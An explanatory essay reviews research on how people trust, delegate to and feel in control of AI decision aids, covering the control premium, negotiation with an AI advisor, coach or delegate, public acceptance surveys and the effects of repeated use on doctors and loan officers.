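Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, asked 218 people with an interest in personnel selection to rate six job applicants. Participants saw each applicant's CV and a suitability score from an AI. The score was accurate for three applicants and 40 per cent too low for the other three. People trusted the accurate scores more and gave ratings closer to them. The wrong scores surprised them, and this surprise statistically accounted for the loss of trust.

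Half of the participants saw explanations of the scores. These made little difference when a score was accurate, but when a score was wrong, people who saw an explanation stayed closer to it. The explanations therefore reduced participants' actual influence when it was most useful. The study did not measure perceived control, and lower trust does not imply a greater sense of control. A recruiter who catches the system's mistake may feel more in charge, or she may feel that she now has to check everything.

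Higher accuracy could plausibly raise or lower an expert's sense of control. An expert who almost always agrees with a good system rarely finds out how much power she has, so she may go on feeling in control even if the system would ignore her objections. But if she often disagrees and usually turns out to be wrong, she may start to feel that the decision is hers only in name. In Coyle's earlier experiment with a mouse pointer, too much help weakened people's sense of agency even though it helped them hit the target.

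*Give Me a Choice* (2024) measured something closer to perceived control, comparing AI systems that restricted people's options to different degrees. People who had a choice felt more autonomous and found the task more meaningful than people who had none, and these differences grew over time. Taking the choice away made decisions more accurate, which the researchers attribute to the AI's high accuracy and the nature of the task.

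Accuracy did not make up for the lost choice in this experiment. But among people who had a choice, those who felt more autonomous also decided more accurately. This is only a correlation, and doing well may have made people feel more autonomous.

### What people pay to keep a decision

Economists measure how much people want control by the control premium, the amount of money someone will give up to make a decision themselves instead of leaving it to somebody else.

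*Control premium*, a reference entry on behavioural economics, describes an experiment by Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014). Participants chose whether to bet on themselves or on another person answering a quiz question correctly. Based on their own beliefs about who would be right, betting on themselves would have maximised their expected earnings in 56 per cent of decisions, but they did so in 65 per cent. On average, they were willing to give up 8 to 15 per cent of their expected earnings. Since the calculation uses their own beliefs, overconfidence should not explain the difference.

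Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2024), in *Measuring Preferences for Algorithms*, offered people a menu of payments for handing a decision to an algorithm. In an invented version, the bank pays the loan officer €1 for each correct decision he makes himself, and various rates for each correct decision he leaves to the AI. He is right 75 per cent of the time and the new AI 95 per cent. If he cares only about money, he should hand over at any rate above 79 cents, since 0.95 × 79 cents is about the 75 cents he expects to earn by deciding himself. If he is willing to sacrifice 15 per cent of his earnings for control, he will hand over only if the rate is at least about 93 cents.

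At an equal rate of €1, this officer would hand the decision to the new AI, which earns him 95 cents per application. He would not have handed it to the old one, because 85 cents is not enough to outweigh his wish for control. An accurate enough AI can therefore overcome a control premium of ordinary size, but it may still not overcome overconfidence. If the officer believed he was right 85 per cent of the time, he would keep the decision himself even with the new AI.

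In the experiment, telling people how well the algorithm performed made them more willing to rely on it when handing over control cost them more than trusting their own assessment, but they still used it less than was best for them.

In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) tested whether people distrust AI in particular. In two laboratory experiments, one on hiring and one on forecasting, participants could delegate to an AI or to another person. They delegated too little to both, even when they knew that both performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the person. This fits Dietvorst and colleagues' earlier finding that people also want to adjust other people's forecasts. If the reluctance comes mainly from a wish to decide for oneself, better accuracy will reduce it only partly.

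The premium varies with the setting. In a laboratory experiment modelled on contracts that let power companies limit a household's electricity use, Korting (2019) found that participants valued control at 9 to 32 per cent more than it was worth to them in money. Dykstra, Exley and Niederle (2022), in *When Do Individuals Give Up Agency?*, found that people gave up a choice more readily when they were less sure what they would choose. Experienced doctors and lenders usually have firm views about a case, so they may be less willing to give up a choice than these participants, who were not making professional decisions.

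Some research suggests that people respond sensibly to a better algorithm. Radboud University's *People are open to algorithms if they benefit from them* reports on experiments that presented human and computer decision-makers in the same way. According to the researcher Schaap, people then preferred whichever option gave them the highest returns or the most control. When an accurate AI permits no changes, people have to choose between returns and control.

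### Advisors, coaches and delegates

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested that choice with a language model in a negotiation experiment. In groups of three, 243 people from an online panel traded coloured chips. Each player privately valued the colours differently, so good trades could benefit both sides. The AI was moderately better at trading than people. All-AI groups achieved 59.5 per cent of the highest possible gain, compared with 53.7 per cent for human groups in an earlier study.

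Each group played three games, with a different kind of AI help in each. Players could decide on every turn whether to use it. The last column shows how much more of the highest possible gain these groups achieved than the earlier human groups did.

| Kind of help | What the AI did | Players who would choose it again | Difference in group gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | Suggested a move that the player could accept or revise | 44% | +0.6 points |
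| Coach | Commented on a move the player had planned | 15% | +2.6 points |
| Delegate | Made the move, with no veto | 19% | +8.4 points |

The remaining 21 per cent of players wanted no AI. People preferred the advisor, but only the groups with access to a delegate seemed to earn noticeably more. That gain was statistically significant before correction for the three comparisons (p = .033) but not after (p = .10), so it may be due to chance.

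Zhu and colleagues attribute the pattern to what they call a human filter. Players with an advisor or coach changed or ignored good suggestions and made cautious, even-handed trades instead, whereas a delegate's offers went straight to the other players. This explanation is plausible, but the data only partly support it. Accepted offers made with the advisor's help were about as numerous as the delegate's and almost as valuable. Most of the difference came from offers that players made without help, which were better in the delegate games. The researchers think the delegate's offers improved trading for everyone.

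The gain of 8.4 points is also larger than the AI's own advantage of 5.8 points, even though the delegate made fewer than half of the accepted offers, which is another reason to suspect that luck inflated the gain. The model took about 10 seconds to respond in 60-second turns, which left players less time to consider advice or coaching but mattered much less when the AI acted by itself. Zhu and colleagues deliberately did not tell players that the AI was better than people, so the preference for the advisor does not show that players knowingly accepted worse results in exchange for control.

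The researchers did not measure perceived control with a scale, but several players mentioned it. One who preferred the advisor wrote, "I also like that I still have full control." Others chose the delegate because they were glad to let someone else decide. Preferences therefore reflect both a wish for control and a wish to avoid effort. The task had no single correct answer, and each player's gain depended on the others' choices, so the results may not carry over to a diagnosis or a credit decision.

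### How much human control the public wants

Better AI has not necessarily made the public more willing to give up human control. In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) surveyed representative samples of Swiss adults before and after the launch of ChatGPT, with 1,514 respondents in early 2022 and 1,488 in the summer of 2023. Both surveys covered seven kinds of decision and four levels of human control, ranging from humans deciding alone to AI deciding alone.

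The share of answers in favour of decisions by humans alone rose from 18 to 26 per cent, and the share rating AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23 to 30 per cent. Average acceptance fell significantly for four of the seven kinds of decision.

AI became more capable between the two surveys, but this does not show that capability caused the change. News coverage of AI also increased sharply, and people may have learned more about its mistakes. The respondents were mostly imagining other people's decisions, so their answers concern who should have formal authority. A patient may want a doctor to have the last word for reasons unrelated to the doctor's own sense of control.

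### What repeated use changes

Most experiments study people in their first hour with a system, but a loan officer may use the same one for years. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour adapts.

They separate several effects that a simple comparison would mix together. Suppose that a hospital measures how accurately doctors diagnose their two-hundredth patient.

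| Help with the first 199 patients | Help with patient 200 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | No AI | 75% |
| No AI | AI | 80% |
| AI | AI | 86% |
| AI | No AI | 71% |

The immediate effect of the AI, the gain for a doctor who has never used it before, is 5 points. The habituation effect, the further gain from having used it on earlier patients, is 6 points. Together these give the global effect of 11 points. The skilling effect is −4 points, because doctors who have relied on the AI do worse without it than doctors who never had it.

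Many trials give each doctor the AI for a random selection of patients. Wang and Baiocchi show that this can give misleading answers, since practice with the AI can also affect how a doctor treats patients without it. They propose that some doctors use the AI throughout, some never use it, and the rest start or stop at different times.

Habituation can also be harmful. Doctors may check the AI's advice less and less, or see so many false alarms that they ignore the real ones, as the clinicians in the earlier sepsis study did. They may also learn when the AI is reliable. Wang and Baiocchi modelled all these possibilities, but their paper is about trial design and does not show which is most common.

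Learning when a very accurate AI is wrong takes many cases. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study had one session, no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right, and the median number of cases was 30. An officer judging 30 applications with the bank's new AI would disagree with it about 7 or 8 times. There is about a 47 per cent chance that he would see no case in which he was right and the AI was wrong. He could hardly learn to recognise such cases, even if someone told him the correct answer every time.

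An officer who judges 40 applications a day would see one of these cases a day, and nine in which only the AI was right. After a few months he might notice what these cases have in common, but only if he learns the outcomes, which is hard in lending.

Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants received feedback on the correct answer. Compared with the better of people or AI working alone, teams seemed to do somewhat better with feedback (g = 0.12) than without it (g = −0.17). The difference was larger when the AI also explained its advice. Teams that got explanations but no feedback clearly did worse than the better of the two (g = −0.31), while teams that got both may have done better (g = 0.3, interval −0.18 to 0.48). None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could explain these results.

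In three studies with data on individual cases, Berger, Burton and colleagues also found that participants' answers moved closer to those of a better-performing AI over time when they had useful signals to learn from. Learning can therefore improve decisions by reducing the expert's actual influence. An officer who learned perfectly from the new system would keep his own answer on about 25 of the 250 applications where he and the system disagree.

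How he would feel about this is unknown. In *Give Me a Choice*, the difference in perceived autonomy grew over time, so a rating from the first session might understate how much people come to resent a system that leaves them no choice. An officer who keeps the right to overrule but rarely has reason to use it might instead grow comfortable, or slowly stop thinking of the decisions as his. Researchers could find out by asking doctors in each of the four groups in the hospital example to rate their sense of control. The last group would be especially informative, since doctors who lose an accurate AI after 199 patients might feel that they have regained control of their decisions, or that they can no longer make them alone.
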